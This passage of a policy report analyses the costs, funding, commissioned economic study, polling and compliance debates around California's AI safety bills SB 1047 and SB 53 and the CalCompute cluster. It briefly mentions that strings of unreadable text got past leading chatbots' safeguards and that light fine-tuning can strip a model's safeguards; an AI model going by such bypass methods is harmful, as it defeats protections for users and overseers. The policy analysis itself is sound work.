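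A rough comparison suggests that the agency's estimate was high. The Department of Justice requested just under $250,000 per position for SB 53. At that rate, $2.5 million would pay ten people for a year, about the time between when the law took effect and when the report was due. Ten people is a lot for one report on seven subjects. However, contractors often cost more than state employees, and someone who can design a large AI cluster costs more than an analyst.

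Members of the consortium would have worked unpaid, and the agency left their expenses out of its estimate. Even $30,000 in expenses would have added only about 1 percent to the total.

The University of California's cost of operating CalCompute is the one item in the estimates that could turn out to be large. Donations could reduce that cost, but the analysis names no donor, and a donor who pays for chips does not necessarily pay for electricity and staff for years afterward. The university also has computing facilities, including the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Echelman (2026) reported in *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that the university and the state's community colleges were discussing expanding their own alternatives to commercial AI products. Existing buildings and staff could make CalCompute cheaper to add, but they could also weaken the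 case for a separate state cluster.

The September 2025 amendments made the Department of Justice's estimate for SB 53 out of date, but the Government Operations Agency's estimate for CalCompute remained usable because the final law still requires that agency to produce the same framework by the same date.

### What it costs to build a cluster

New York's Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutions that share a computing center for AI research at the University at Buffalo, gives an idea of the sums involved. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in January 2024, she put its funding at more than $400 million, with up to $275 million to come from the state and more than $125 million from the founding institutions and private donors. New York expanded the project the following year, bringing the total to more than $500 million.

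New York's share of the original Empire AI plan was 110 times the $2.5 million that California's agency wanted for planning. CalCompute could cost more or less than Empire AI's $400 million, because California could choose a larger or smaller cluster. The $400 million also includes both construction and funding for later years, so it is not a yearly cost. Still, if California built something similar, the planning estimate would be well under 1 percent of the total. Donors and universities promised less than a third of Empire AI's original funding, so with the same split, California taxpayers would pay most of the cost.

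Size matters most, as a simple example shows. The prices here are assumptions chosen for the arithmetic. Suppose that a cluster has 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and that electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Then:

- The chips cost 1,000 × $30,000 = $30 million.
- Electricity costs 1,400 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.20, or about $2.5 million a year.

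Electricity for this small cluster would cost as much each year as the agency wanted for the entire planning project. Networking equipment, storage, a building and staff would cost extra.

The law requires CalCompute to own its machines. In the same example, if renting a chip costs $2 an hour, renting 1,000 of them around the clock costs about $17.5 million a year. If staff and space for the state's own cluster cost $5 million a year, running it costs $7.5 million with electricity, which is $10 million less than renting. The state would recover its $30 million in three years.

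That result depends on keeping the chips busy. If researchers needed them only half the time, renting would cost about $8.8 million a year and running the state's own cluster about $6.2 million. Recovering the $30 million would take almost 12 years, by which time the chips would be badly out of date. Whether a public cluster saves or wastes money therefore depends on how many people share it, so the required report on who would use CalCompute is as important for judging its cost as the price of chips.

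### Whether the state funded the plan

SB 53's CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and there is no sign that the legislature has. The 2025–26 budget was already in place when Newsom signed the bill. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigned for the project and offered to nominate members of the consortium, later reported that the state had appointed no members and could not appoint any without an appropriation.

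In April 2026, the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) included one 2026–27 budget request for carrying out SB 53. The Department of Technology sought one permanent manager and $360,000 in one-time money for its own duties under the law. Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's *Agenda* (2026) for April 28 listed the same request but nothing for CalCompute among the Government Operations Agency's proposals.

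The governor revises his January budget proposal each May. CalCompute was not among the three new requests for the agency that the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review listed on May 21, two of which were about job training grants and one about data sharing. It was also not among the agency's five items on the committee's list for a vote a week later. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reported that the state left the project out of the budget during a May review. The April agendas suggest that the governor had not asked for the money earlier in the year either. The legislature could still have added money in June, but this is unlikely because the agency never assembled the consortium.

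The cost of the plan does not seem to explain the decision. For the same budget, the governor requested $4 million a year for the agency to run the California Education Learning Lab, which gives grants to college faculty, and nearly $3.6 million for the first year of a new Office of Civil Rights. Both requests are larger than CalCompute's one-time $2.5 million and would continue every year. The legislature had required the civil rights office in bills passed in 2025, whereas SB 53 did not require the state to do anything about CalCompute. Officials may also have hesitated to pay for a plan that would probably lead to a request for hundreds of millions of dollars more, though nobody involved has given that as a reason.

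### The independent report

An outside group took over the work in 2026. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the group had already been working with the Government Operations Agency and formed a consortium itself, with the agency's "blessing". Members include researchers from seven California universities as well as New York's Empire AI. The group appears to be the one that earlier campaigned for an appropriation, and it shares its website with the nonprofit called CalCompute.

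In an appeal for donations, CalCompute described itself as "not a government agency" and reported that its working groups met daily and its full computing group weekly. The CalCompute consortium that has been meeting is therefore not the one in the law. It asked for $3,700 for AI language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 to rent computing power. The total is about half of 1 percent of what the state agency had expected to spend. This is weak evidence that the agency's estimate was too high, because the appeal covers only tools, not the value of the members' time.

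The group planned to finish its analysis of existing infrastructure, costs and funding in September 2026, its governance recommendations in October, and the rest in December. StateScoop reported on December 1 that the group still expected to publish by January 1. Romo described a map showing which institutions have computing capacity, which need more, and how they could share it. The cost analysis matters most for the state budget, but it is unclear whether the group finished it in September as planned.

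Without an appropriation, the official consortium does not exist, and nobody has a duty to appoint its members. The Government Operations Agency will not break the law if it misses the January 1, 2027 deadline for reporting to the legislature. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the official register of reports that agencies owe the legislature, still lists that date, but it only repeats the deadline in a section that has not taken effect. If legislators fund the section later, they will probably need to set a new deadline. The rest of SB 53 is unaffected because only the CalCompute section depends on an appropriation.

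The independent report can inform legislators, but it cannot replace the official one. The law gives the mandate for this work to 14 people whom state officials choose, including three from labor organizations, though the group claims to have "the mandate" itself. A private group's cost estimate would not bind the state. The group's members also want the cluster built, so legislators would have reason to ask for an independent check of the figures.

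### A proposal to charge AI developers

The Government Operations Agency has since proposed a way to pay for the cluster itself. According to StateScoop, the agency's November 2026 report on AI safety recommends establishing CalCompute as a publicly owned resource where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems, check safety measures and look for security risks. The money would come from a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems for safety. Romo supported the recommendations but said safety oversight was only a small part of what communities need from public computing.

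The surcharge would move the cost from taxpayers to AI companies, as SB 1047's fees would have done for the Frontier Model Division. How much it raised would depend on how much developers spent on verification. A 10 percent surcharge would bring in $10 million a year only if developers paid verification organizations $100 million a year. The agency's recommendations, which Newsom's office announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include making independent testing and verification compulsory. If the legislature rejects that part, developers may buy little verification, and the surcharge would then raise little. Even if the legislature accepts it, the state would have to buy the machines before it had collected much of the money, so CalCompute would still need a loan, donations or an appropriation to start.

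## The commissioned economic study of SB 1047 and the polls on each side

The official estimates for SB 1047 covered only state spending. The main attempt to assess its effect on the wider economy was *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, a study by the private economics firm Encina Advisors dated August 12, 2024. Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state if the bill passed, but it did not estimate how many companies, workers or dollars California would lose. Polls published by supporters that summer found as many as 77 percent of California voters in favor of the bill, while a poll published by opponents found 28 percent.

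### Who was behind the study

Encina did not name a funder. The study is on the website of the California Foundation for Commerce and Education, which is linked to the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the business group that led the coalition against SB 1047. CalChamber had previously publicized Encina's work on bills it opposed, so it or its foundation very probably commissioned this study.

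CalChamber's *Economic Impact Study Estimates Job Losses*, from 2022, lists Encina's estimates for four earlier bills. Encina put the loss at between 340,600 and 1.02 million jobs for a bill requiring large employers to pay overtime after 32 hours a week, and at about 2,100 jobs for one on publishing pay data. It gave no such figure for SB 1047, explaining that the AI industry was too new for the loss to be easy to quantify. That explanation is fair, because an overtime rule raises wages by an amount economists can calculate, whereas SB 1047 would have affected companies mostly through new duties and the fear of lawsuits. But without an estimate, Encina had little basis for calling the loss substantial.

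CalChamber's *2024 Job Killer List* covers 18 bills, including one on pricing algorithms, but not SB 1047. The Chamber may have had tactical reasons for leaving it out, so this is weak evidence of how harmful it thought the bill would be for employment. Still, the omission is odd if the Chamber expected much of an industry to leave.

### The missing departure rate

Most of the study's six pages describe how much AI business California has. Encina reported that the state was home to 32 of the 50 private AI companies that *Forbes* considered most promising. AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6 percent of the world total. Encina inferred that California had "the most to lose" from bad regulation. It argued that SB 1047 would make companies uncertain about their legal liability. It added that they could move to other American states, which already had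 AI centers and would be cheaper to reach than other countries.

Encina's argument lacks an estimate of the share of companies or workers that would leave because of the bill. Encina could have surveyed companies or studied the effects of earlier technology laws, but it reported doing neither. The size of California's AI industry puts an upper limit on the possible loss, but it doesn't show whether the actual loss would be close to that limit or close to zero.

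Encina's evidence that startups would face uncertainty is also thin. Both of its main points come from a Q&A by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that, according to the progressive magazine The American Prospect, was running an "all-out campaign" against the bill.

One point was that it was unclear whether the $100 million training cost included researchers' salaries, data or earlier training runs. The final text counted only the price of computing power. The other was that more startups would cross the bill's computing threshold as computing power grew. However, the separate cost threshold would still have exempted cheaper models.

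Encina's funding figures suggest that the bill would have covered few startups directly. The $27.4 billion came from 803 deals, an average of $34 million, which is about a third of the minimum cost of training a new covered model. A few very large deals probably raise this average, so a typical startup would have had much less. The bill could still have covered some startups under its lower threshold for further training of an existing covered model.

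Encina had a better argument about established companies. Researchers had shown in 2023 that certain strings of unreadable text could get past the safeguards of several leading models, including ChatGPT and Claude. Encina reasoned that a developer might therefore be unable to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk. Any law that bans the release of dangerous models faces this difficulty. However, a model can carry some risk that isn't unreasonable, and *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) lists the required level of confidence in a model's safety among the provisions that opponents had misrepresented. Developers also could not have avoided the requirement by moving to another state, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, as The American Prospect noted.

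### Errors and gaps in the figures

Encina wrote that California's revenue from capital gains taxes had grown from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, which it called a 32 percent increase. The correct figure is:

($17.6 billion − $7.6 billion) ÷ $7.6 billion = 1.32, or about 132 percent.

Someone apparently dropped the first digit, which makes the growth look smaller and so did not help Encina's case. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*, published on August 21, 2024, repeated the mistake.

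Encina wrote that California "received" an estimated $17.6 billion from capital gains in 2023. Its source, the State of California's *Revenue Estimates* of January 2023, gives that figure as a forecast, which officials had completed the previous November, before the tax year began. They expected revenue from capital gains to fall by 42 percent in two years, from a record $30.4 billion in 2021 to $17.6 billion in 2023, and warned that it had always been volatile. Encina did not mention the expected fall and predicted "similar growth over the next decade" because of AI.

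Encina used a forecast of $174 billion in capital gains for 2023, but newer figures were available. The State of California's *Revenue Estimates* of May 2024 put the gains that Californians had reported for that year at $137 billion. If tax revenue fell in proportion, the state received about $13.9 billion. The total also covers gains from every kind of asset and industry. Encina acknowledged that AI companies produced "just a portion" of it but did not estimate how large a portion.

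The employment figures are similarly weak because they cover a single official industry code, 541715, which Encina says includes many AI research companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023 California had 3,496 workplaces under this code, with 111,259 workers who earned $215,968 on average. Ask Kodiak's directory entry for the code, *Research and Development in the Physical, Engineering, and Life Sciences*, covers research in agriculture, chemistry, forestry, medicine, physics and veterinary science as well as computers, so the 111,259 workers include many who don't work on AI. The code also leaves out AI staff at workplaces whose main business isn't research, such as those selling software. The true number of AI workers could therefore be higher or lower.

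Two of Encina's hiring figures are hard to reconcile. Bay Area companies accounted for 59 percent of all AI-related job postings in the United States according to one source, but the whole of California accounted for 15.31 percent according to another. The sources may have defined AI jobs differently, or Bay Area companies may have advertised many jobs in other states. Encina printed both figures without comment, and CalChamber used only the higher one.

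The Chamber's summary also left out the industry code, so readers could not tell that the "AI-related sector" included chemists and veterinary researchers. It omitted Encina's statement that the loss was difficult to quantify, and presented the job and tax totals as "a glimpse at the potential fallout" if the companies left. By the time the summary appeared, legislators had amended the bill that Encina studied.

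### What a 1 percent departure would cost

Encina's figures can still be used to work out what California would lose at a given departure rate. Encina estimated that the 111,259 workers paid about $1.86 billion a year in state income tax, or roughly $16,700 each, assuming that all of them filed as single people. If 1 percent of them left, the lost tax would be:

$1.86 billion × 0.01 = $18.6 million a year.

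| Share of workers who leave | Number of workers | Income tax lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | $1.9 million |
| 0.5% | 556 | $9.3 million |
| 1% | 1,113 | $18.6 million |
| 10% | 11,126 | $186 million |

This calculation gives the loss if 1 percent of workers leave, but the 1 percent is only an example. Encina's study gives no evidence that this share is more likely than 0.1 percent or 10 percent. A forecast would need evidence of how many workers would leave because of SB 1047.

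The calculation also assumes that the workers who leave earn the average wage and that nobody replaces them. The loss would be smaller if other California companies expanded and hired people from elsewhere. It could be larger if the people who left were senior AI researchers, who probably earn more than the average for this industry code. The calculation leaves out capital gains and company taxes too. State officials reported that the top 1 percent of earners paid 49 percent of California's personal income tax in 2020, so losing a few wealthy founders could reduce tax revenue more than losing several hundred of their employees.

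Even a low departure rate could cost the state more than administering the law. If about 300 to 600 of these workers left (0.27 to 0.54 percent of the total), the lost income tax would equal the $5 million to $10 million a year estimated for SB 1047's Division and board. Losing the income tax from about 120 workers would match the Department of Justice's $2 million estimate for SB 53. An official estimate could therefore be accurate about administrative spending but leave out the largest effect on the state budget.

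However, these percentages look small partly because Encina's base is all the researchers under the industry code. Six hundred people would be a much larger share of the staff at the few developers SB 1047 covered, so a loss of that size might require one of them to move a large part of its workforce.

California's economy would lose more than the state would lose in tax. One percent of the workers in Encina's figures together earned about $240 million a year. If they moved to Texas and did the same jobs there, California would lose that income, but the United States would lose little.

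### How the polls described the bill

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which co-sponsored SB 1047, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, conducted several more polls, including its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July and its *Poll* of August 4 and 5. AIPI's director wrote the questions for another poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. On the other side, the Chamber promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision. Rosenblatt's memo *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) gives the results.

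| Dates in 2024 | Poll | People surveyed in California | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | David Binder Research | 800 likely voters | 77% | Not in the summary |
| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 respondents | 59% | 20% |
| August 4–5 | AIPI | 1,000 voters | 65% | 25% |
| August 9–12 | Rosenblatt, for Bold Decision | 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% |
| September 13–14 | AIPI, with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% |

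The American Prospect reported another AIPI poll from late August that found 70 percent support. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported the highest figure, with 80 percent of 1,136 registered voters nationwide wanting Newsom to sign the bill. The group had co-sponsored the bill, and most of those polled would not have paid for any damage to California's economy.

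Bold Decision presented only the case against the bill in its question. It told respondents that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out bureaucrats' orders. It added that some people thought such rules would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. The question did not mention safety or catastrophic harm.

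Parts of this description were wrong. The Frontier Model Division was still in the bill when the poll took place, but it would mainly have reviewed developers' own certifications. Fines could have reached tens of millions of dollars only for very expensive models, which small startups could rarely afford to train. A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. Wiener replied that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

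An earlier question in the same poll may also have influenced the answers. It told respondents, without naming the experts, that experts thought AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. Eleven million is about 100 times the number of workers in Encina's industry code. Reading this would have given respondents more reason to worry about a law that might drive AI companies away.

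David Binder Research's question was also one-sided, but in the bill's favor. The pollster told respondents that companies would have to test the most powerful AI systems and add reasonable safeguards if someone could use them to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. It did not mention any cost, new agency or objection to the bill. AIPI's July question was more balanced. It included supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, then opponents' arguments that the bill would harm innovation, push companies out of California and hit small developers hardest.

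### Why the results diverged

The August polls by AIPI and Bold Decision are the best pair to compare because they took place within nine days of each other and were about the same size. AIPI found 65 percent support, and Bold Decision found 28 percent. Their margins of error, 4.9 and 3.1 percentage points, are far too small to explain the 37-point gap. Bold Decision surveyed likely voters, while AIPI described its sample only as voters, but the September poll also surveyed likely voters and found 62 percent support. The wording of the questions therefore most likely explains the gap.

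A warning that companies might leave was probably not enough on its own to turn people against the bill. AIPI's July question included that warning, and support still led by 39 points. Bold Decision's question differed mainly in that it left out the bill's purpose and included a claim that the bill would fine small startups.

Many people also had no firm opinion on SB 1047. In AIPI's July poll, 38 percent were not sure whether their state legislators should vote for it, even after reading about the bill. Anyone who first heard of the bill from a pollster had to rely on the pollster's description.

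The September poll deserves the most weight because a critic helped to write it. It found that support led opposition by 37 points, nearly the same margin as in AIPI's earlier polls. Support was weaker when respondents read more of the case against the bill, with 54 percent agreeing more with the supporters' arguments and 28 percent with the opponents'. When the pollsters also named prominent people and groups on each side, the split narrowed to 48 percent and 33 percent. However, the poll's main question mentioned the opponents' concerns about open-source AI and the concentration of power but not jobs or companies leaving, so it is less useful than the July poll for judging how voters reacted to the possible economic cost.

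Wording also affected answers about who should regulate AI. Bold Decision found that 51 percent preferred the federal government and 25 percent the state. In the September poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34 percent wanted only federal regulation. A voter could prefer a federal law and still want California to act if there isn't one.

### What the polls show about economic effects

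In the summary, Rosenblatt describes voters as very concerned that bills like SB 1047 would hurt jobs and the California economy, but none of the five questions in the memo asked about this. Bold Decision told respondents that companies might leave and then asked whether they supported the bill, so the result shows how they reacted to the warning, not whether they believed it.

Even a well-worded question about jobs would have measured only what voters expected, and ordinary voters have no special knowledge of where AI companies will put their offices. Workers in the industry know more. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that 64 percent of tech workers in the July poll supported the bill and 17 percent opposed it. This suggests that most of them did not expect to lose their jobs because of it, but they were only part of a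 sample of 1,000, and most tech workers do not decide whether a company moves.

Polls are better evidence of which risks voters are willing to accept. In July, AIPI asked respondents whether California should lead on AI regulation or avoid harsh rules that could push companies out. Fifty-seven percent chose leading, 16 percent chose avoiding harsh rules, and 27 percent were not sure. AIPI did not say how many companies might leave, so the answers don't show how large a loss voters would have tolerated.

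The parts of SB 1047 that would have cost the state the most were among the least popular in the July poll. Support was 53 percent for the Frontier Model Division and 54 percent for a public computing cluster, compared with 74 percent for safety measures on advanced models. Few people opposed the division or the cluster, and about a third were unsure. The questions did not include prices, so voters were not reacting to the cost.

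SB 53 does not seem to have prompted competing polls as SB 1047 did. The nearest equivalent is *TOP-PPP POLL*, published in May 2026 by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group. It covered only one California congressional district and found that most voters there opposed their Republican congressman's efforts to weaken protections against catastrophic AI risk. It did not estimate what SB 53 costs.

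## Claims about what compliance would cost AI developers

Nobody appears to have produced a sound estimate of what SB 1047 or SB 53 would cost an AI developer. The closest figure comes from a think-tank researcher who asked several chatbots how much work a similar New York law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, would create for one company. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. Most of the debate about California's bills involved no figures. Opponents called compliance expensive, supporters called it cheap, and both argued from the wording of bills that legislators kept amending. The wording is enough to settle some of these claims, but others needed data that neither side published.

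### What developers would pay for

Writing safety plans and reports takes staff time, and tests and outside audits cost money. A developer may also have to delay releasing a model, reveal information that helps its competitors, or pay fines and damages. The two bills covered different companies.

| Part of the cost | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Every developer of a covered model writes a protocol before training and reviews it yearly | Large developers write a framework, follow it and review it yearly |
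| Testing | Every developer of a covered model tests it before release | No required tests; large developers describe their own and carry them out |
| Shutdown | Developers and operators of computing clusters must be able to shut models down | No requirement |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor | None |
| Incident reports | Every developer of a covered model | Every frontier developer |
| Legal exposure | Fines that rise with the cost of training, plus damages | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
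| Delay | No release while the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, approval or waiting period |
| Disclosure | Developers publish their protocols, with redactions | Large developers publish frameworks and risk summaries, with redactions; all frontier developers publish basic facts about new models |

SB 53 creates little paperwork for a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less. The developer's report on a new model must give the company's website, contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A company able to train a frontier model could probably write this in a day. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that a developer could also put the information in a model card, a document about a model's abilities and limits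 that many developers already publish.

### Startups and the cost threshold

Opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would burden startups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that new developers would have to invest heavily in compliance and monitoring long before they knew whether their products were viable.

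This fear had some basis in the early bill. The version the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed in April had no minimum training cost. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any other model likely to perform about as well on common tests. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a startup might eventually have trained a covered model cheaply. By June the bill no longer included the performance criterion and covered new models only if their computing cost more than $100 million.

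After that change, falling computing prices could no longer bring small companies under the bill, but rising budgets could still have brought in more companies. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the most computing-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. A company that spent $20 million on its largest model and increased its spending at that rate would spend $48 million the next year and $115 million the year after. The bill would then cover it, but a company with that budget is unlikely to be a small startup.

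The indirect effects on startups are harder to judge because they depend on how companies would have reacted, which can't be determined from the bill's text. Many startups build products on larger companies' models, and they would have suffered if those companies had raised prices or withheld models because of SB 1047. Chamber of Progress also predicted that the bill would entrench the largest developers by discouraging new rivals.

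### Claims about early certification, guidance and jail

CalChamber's coalition of trade groups, which included TechNet, argued that an early version of SB 1047 put developers in a "perpetual catch-22". To be exempt from most of the bill's duties, a developer had to determine before training a model that it would not be dangerous, but the coalition pointed out that a model can't be tested until it has been trained. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in June 2024 that the provision was confusing.

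But the coalition overstated the bill's effect when it concluded that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. A developer that did not qualify for the exemption could still train its model if it put in place safeguards such as cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol.

The committee's amendments abolished the exemption, which ended the catch-22 but probably raised the total cost of compliance, because developers of harmless covered models would now have to do the same work as everyone else. They also made outside audits compulsory, where the earlier version had only planned an optional system for accrediting auditors. Later changes lowered some burdens, but not every amendment made the bill cheaper to comply with.

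A group of House Democrats claimed that SB 1047 would force developers to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. Supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require developers to follow the guidance, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published some in July 2024. The supporters were right about the bill as it then stood. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that the final text said developers "shall consider" such guidance. The April version, however, would have required developers without a safety determination to implement all applicable guidance.

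The accelerator Y Combinator organized a letter in which startups claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The perjury penalty that legislators later removed applied only to deliberately false statements, so it did not cover an honest failure to foresee misuse.

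### Modified and open-weight models

The effect on open-weight models was a more serious problem. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can run and change the model. Developers can't then take the weights back or control what others do with them.

CalChamber's coalition objected that developers would have to build a "full shutdown" capability into models they no longer controlled. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who later helped lead the governor's working group, warned that the bill would harm open-source AI. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Lovely accused her, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator of making false claims about the bill.

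The June amendments largely answered the objection about shutdown. They limited the duty to models and copies under the developer's own control, so a developer did not have to be able to switch off a copy that a stranger had downloaded. They also let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware instead of the model. Supporters wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could still publish the weights of a covered model if they tested it first and reasonably determined that it lacked certain highly dangerous abilities.

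Deciding who should be responsible for a modified model was harder. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small amount of new data. Under the June version, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. Below that amount, the original developer remained responsible for guarding against critical harm from the modified copy.

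The Assembly committee's staff, who supported the bill, doubted that an original developer could do this. They cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI reported that fine-tuning began to change its models' behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens by the staff's calculation. That is about one 65-millionth of the original training data. A very small amount of fine-tuning might therefore remove a model's safeguards, but the bill left the original developer responsible until someone had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a new covered model.

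A later amendment added a cost threshold, making a company responsible for a fine-tuned model only if it also spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. This would have made little difference at first. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, well above the new threshold. The $10 million minimum would have mattered once computing prices had fallen by more than two thirds, or if regulators had lowered the threshold for operations.

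The amendment protected startups that adapt other companies' models by leaving more of the responsibility with the original developer, so it did little for a company such as Meta, which published the weights of its models. The final text required developers to take reasonable care, so a catastrophe involving a modified model would not automatically have made the original developer liable. But a developer that knew its safeguards were easy to remove might have decided that publishing the weights was too risky. It is unknown how many models developers would have withheld for this reason.

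Keeping a model's weights private could be a cost or a benefit, depending on the model. The bill was meant to keep weights private when a model could help someone kill thousands of people. But if a developer withheld a harmless model only out of fear of lawsuits, researchers and startups would lose something useful. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded several AI companies, and CalChamber's coalition both argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications instead of the underlying technology.

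### How developers and supporters judged the burden

Anthropic, which expected SB 1047 to apply to it, wrote to Newsom after the August amendments that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours" (Anthropic, 2024). In the same letter, which ThePrint quotes, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous.

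Anthropic's judgment deserves some weight because the company would have had to pay for compliance and knew what its own safety work involved. But the judgment was general and included no estimate in dollars or hours. "Companies like ours" also excludes small developers, and Anthropic may have expected the bill to cost it less than it would cost competitors that had done less safety work.

In the letter, Anthropic also called the burden feasible given the importance of preventing serious misuse of AI, which the company thought might be possible within one to three years. Someone who considered such misuse unlikely could agree with Anthropic about the amount of work and still oppose the bill.

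Other large developers were less favorable. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California an unfavorable place to develop and release AI. OpenAI argued that it would create an uncertain legal environment and that the federal government should regulate AI instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Duplication can be costly if two governments require different reports about the same model, but much less so if a company can send both the same document.

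Supporters argued that developers were already doing much of what the bill required. The Assembly committee's staff called the requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, compared the bill's testing rules to voluntary commitments that several companies had made to the White House, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. These arguments support the claim that compliance would add only modest costs. Wiener went further, telling reporters that the "light-touch" bill would not "in any way impede innovation" (Fortune, 2024), but the bill could block a model's release, which would impede some innovation.

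### Objections to SB 53

SB 53 dropped the release ban, the mandatory tests and the shutdown requirement, so the debate in 2025 was mainly about paperwork and disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduced a letter from CalChamber, TechNet and other trade groups about the July 8 version. The groups warned that developers would face "substantial compliance costs" because they would have to assess and prevent every risk from other people's use of their models. The bill did not require this, but it did require developers to publish how they assessed and reduced catastrophic risks, without setting a standard for doing so.

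The trade groups had more specific objections too:

- Separate transparency reports would duplicate model cards.
- Developers might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days.
- A developer could not report incidents involving models that other companies had modified and now controlled.
- Detailed descriptions of cybersecurity would help attackers, much as if a bank published the locations of its cameras.
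- Companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

The final law addressed several of these points. It accepts model cards, lets developers amend incident reports, and starts the 15-day period only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never learns of an incident in someone else's system has nothing to report. The committee staff's September list of changes does not include the 60-day grace period.

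Chamber of Progress argued in a letter that SB 53 required detailed planning for "every conceivable misuse scenario" and would place a heavy burden on startups. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) was still quoting the letter when the bill reached its final vote. By then the text contradicted both claims, because the planning duties applied only to large frontier developers and only to catastrophic risks. Chamber of Progress also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in neither the July nor the September version of the bill.

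The objection about secrets is harder for outsiders to assess, because a company couldn't show exactly what it had lost without revealing the secret. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as their reasons for removing it allow. Chamber of Progress feared that even these descriptions could reveal business strategies.

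SB 53's sponsors claimed that it would add very little work. In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Encode (2025) and its allies wrote that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" and that smaller companies would face no burden. The claim about smaller companies was true of the July 17 version, which applied only to large developers, but the final law requires smaller frontier developers to write a short report on each new model and to report incidents.

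The sponsors' argument relies on marginal cost, the amount a company spends only because of the law. If a developer already spends $10 million a year on safety work and needs to spend $10.5 million to comply, the marginal cost is $500,000. This cost could be low for companies that had voluntarily committed to testing their models and adopting safety protocols. A press release from Wiener's office listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

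Even a company that kept all its commitments would have some compliance costs under SB 53, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it. Lawyers will want to check documents that engineers once published on their own, and the company will need records to prove that it did what it promised. Companies might also promise less, which would lower their costs but make the law less useful.

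The claim that a law will change little is also in tension with the claim that it will make AI safer. If every company already did everything SB 53 requires, the law would cost them almost nothing, but it would improve safety only by stopping them from dropping those practices later. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores argued both that such laws formalize what responsible companies already do and that AI companies have broken voluntary commitments. Both can be true, but then most of the cost falls on companies that had been doing less than the law requires.

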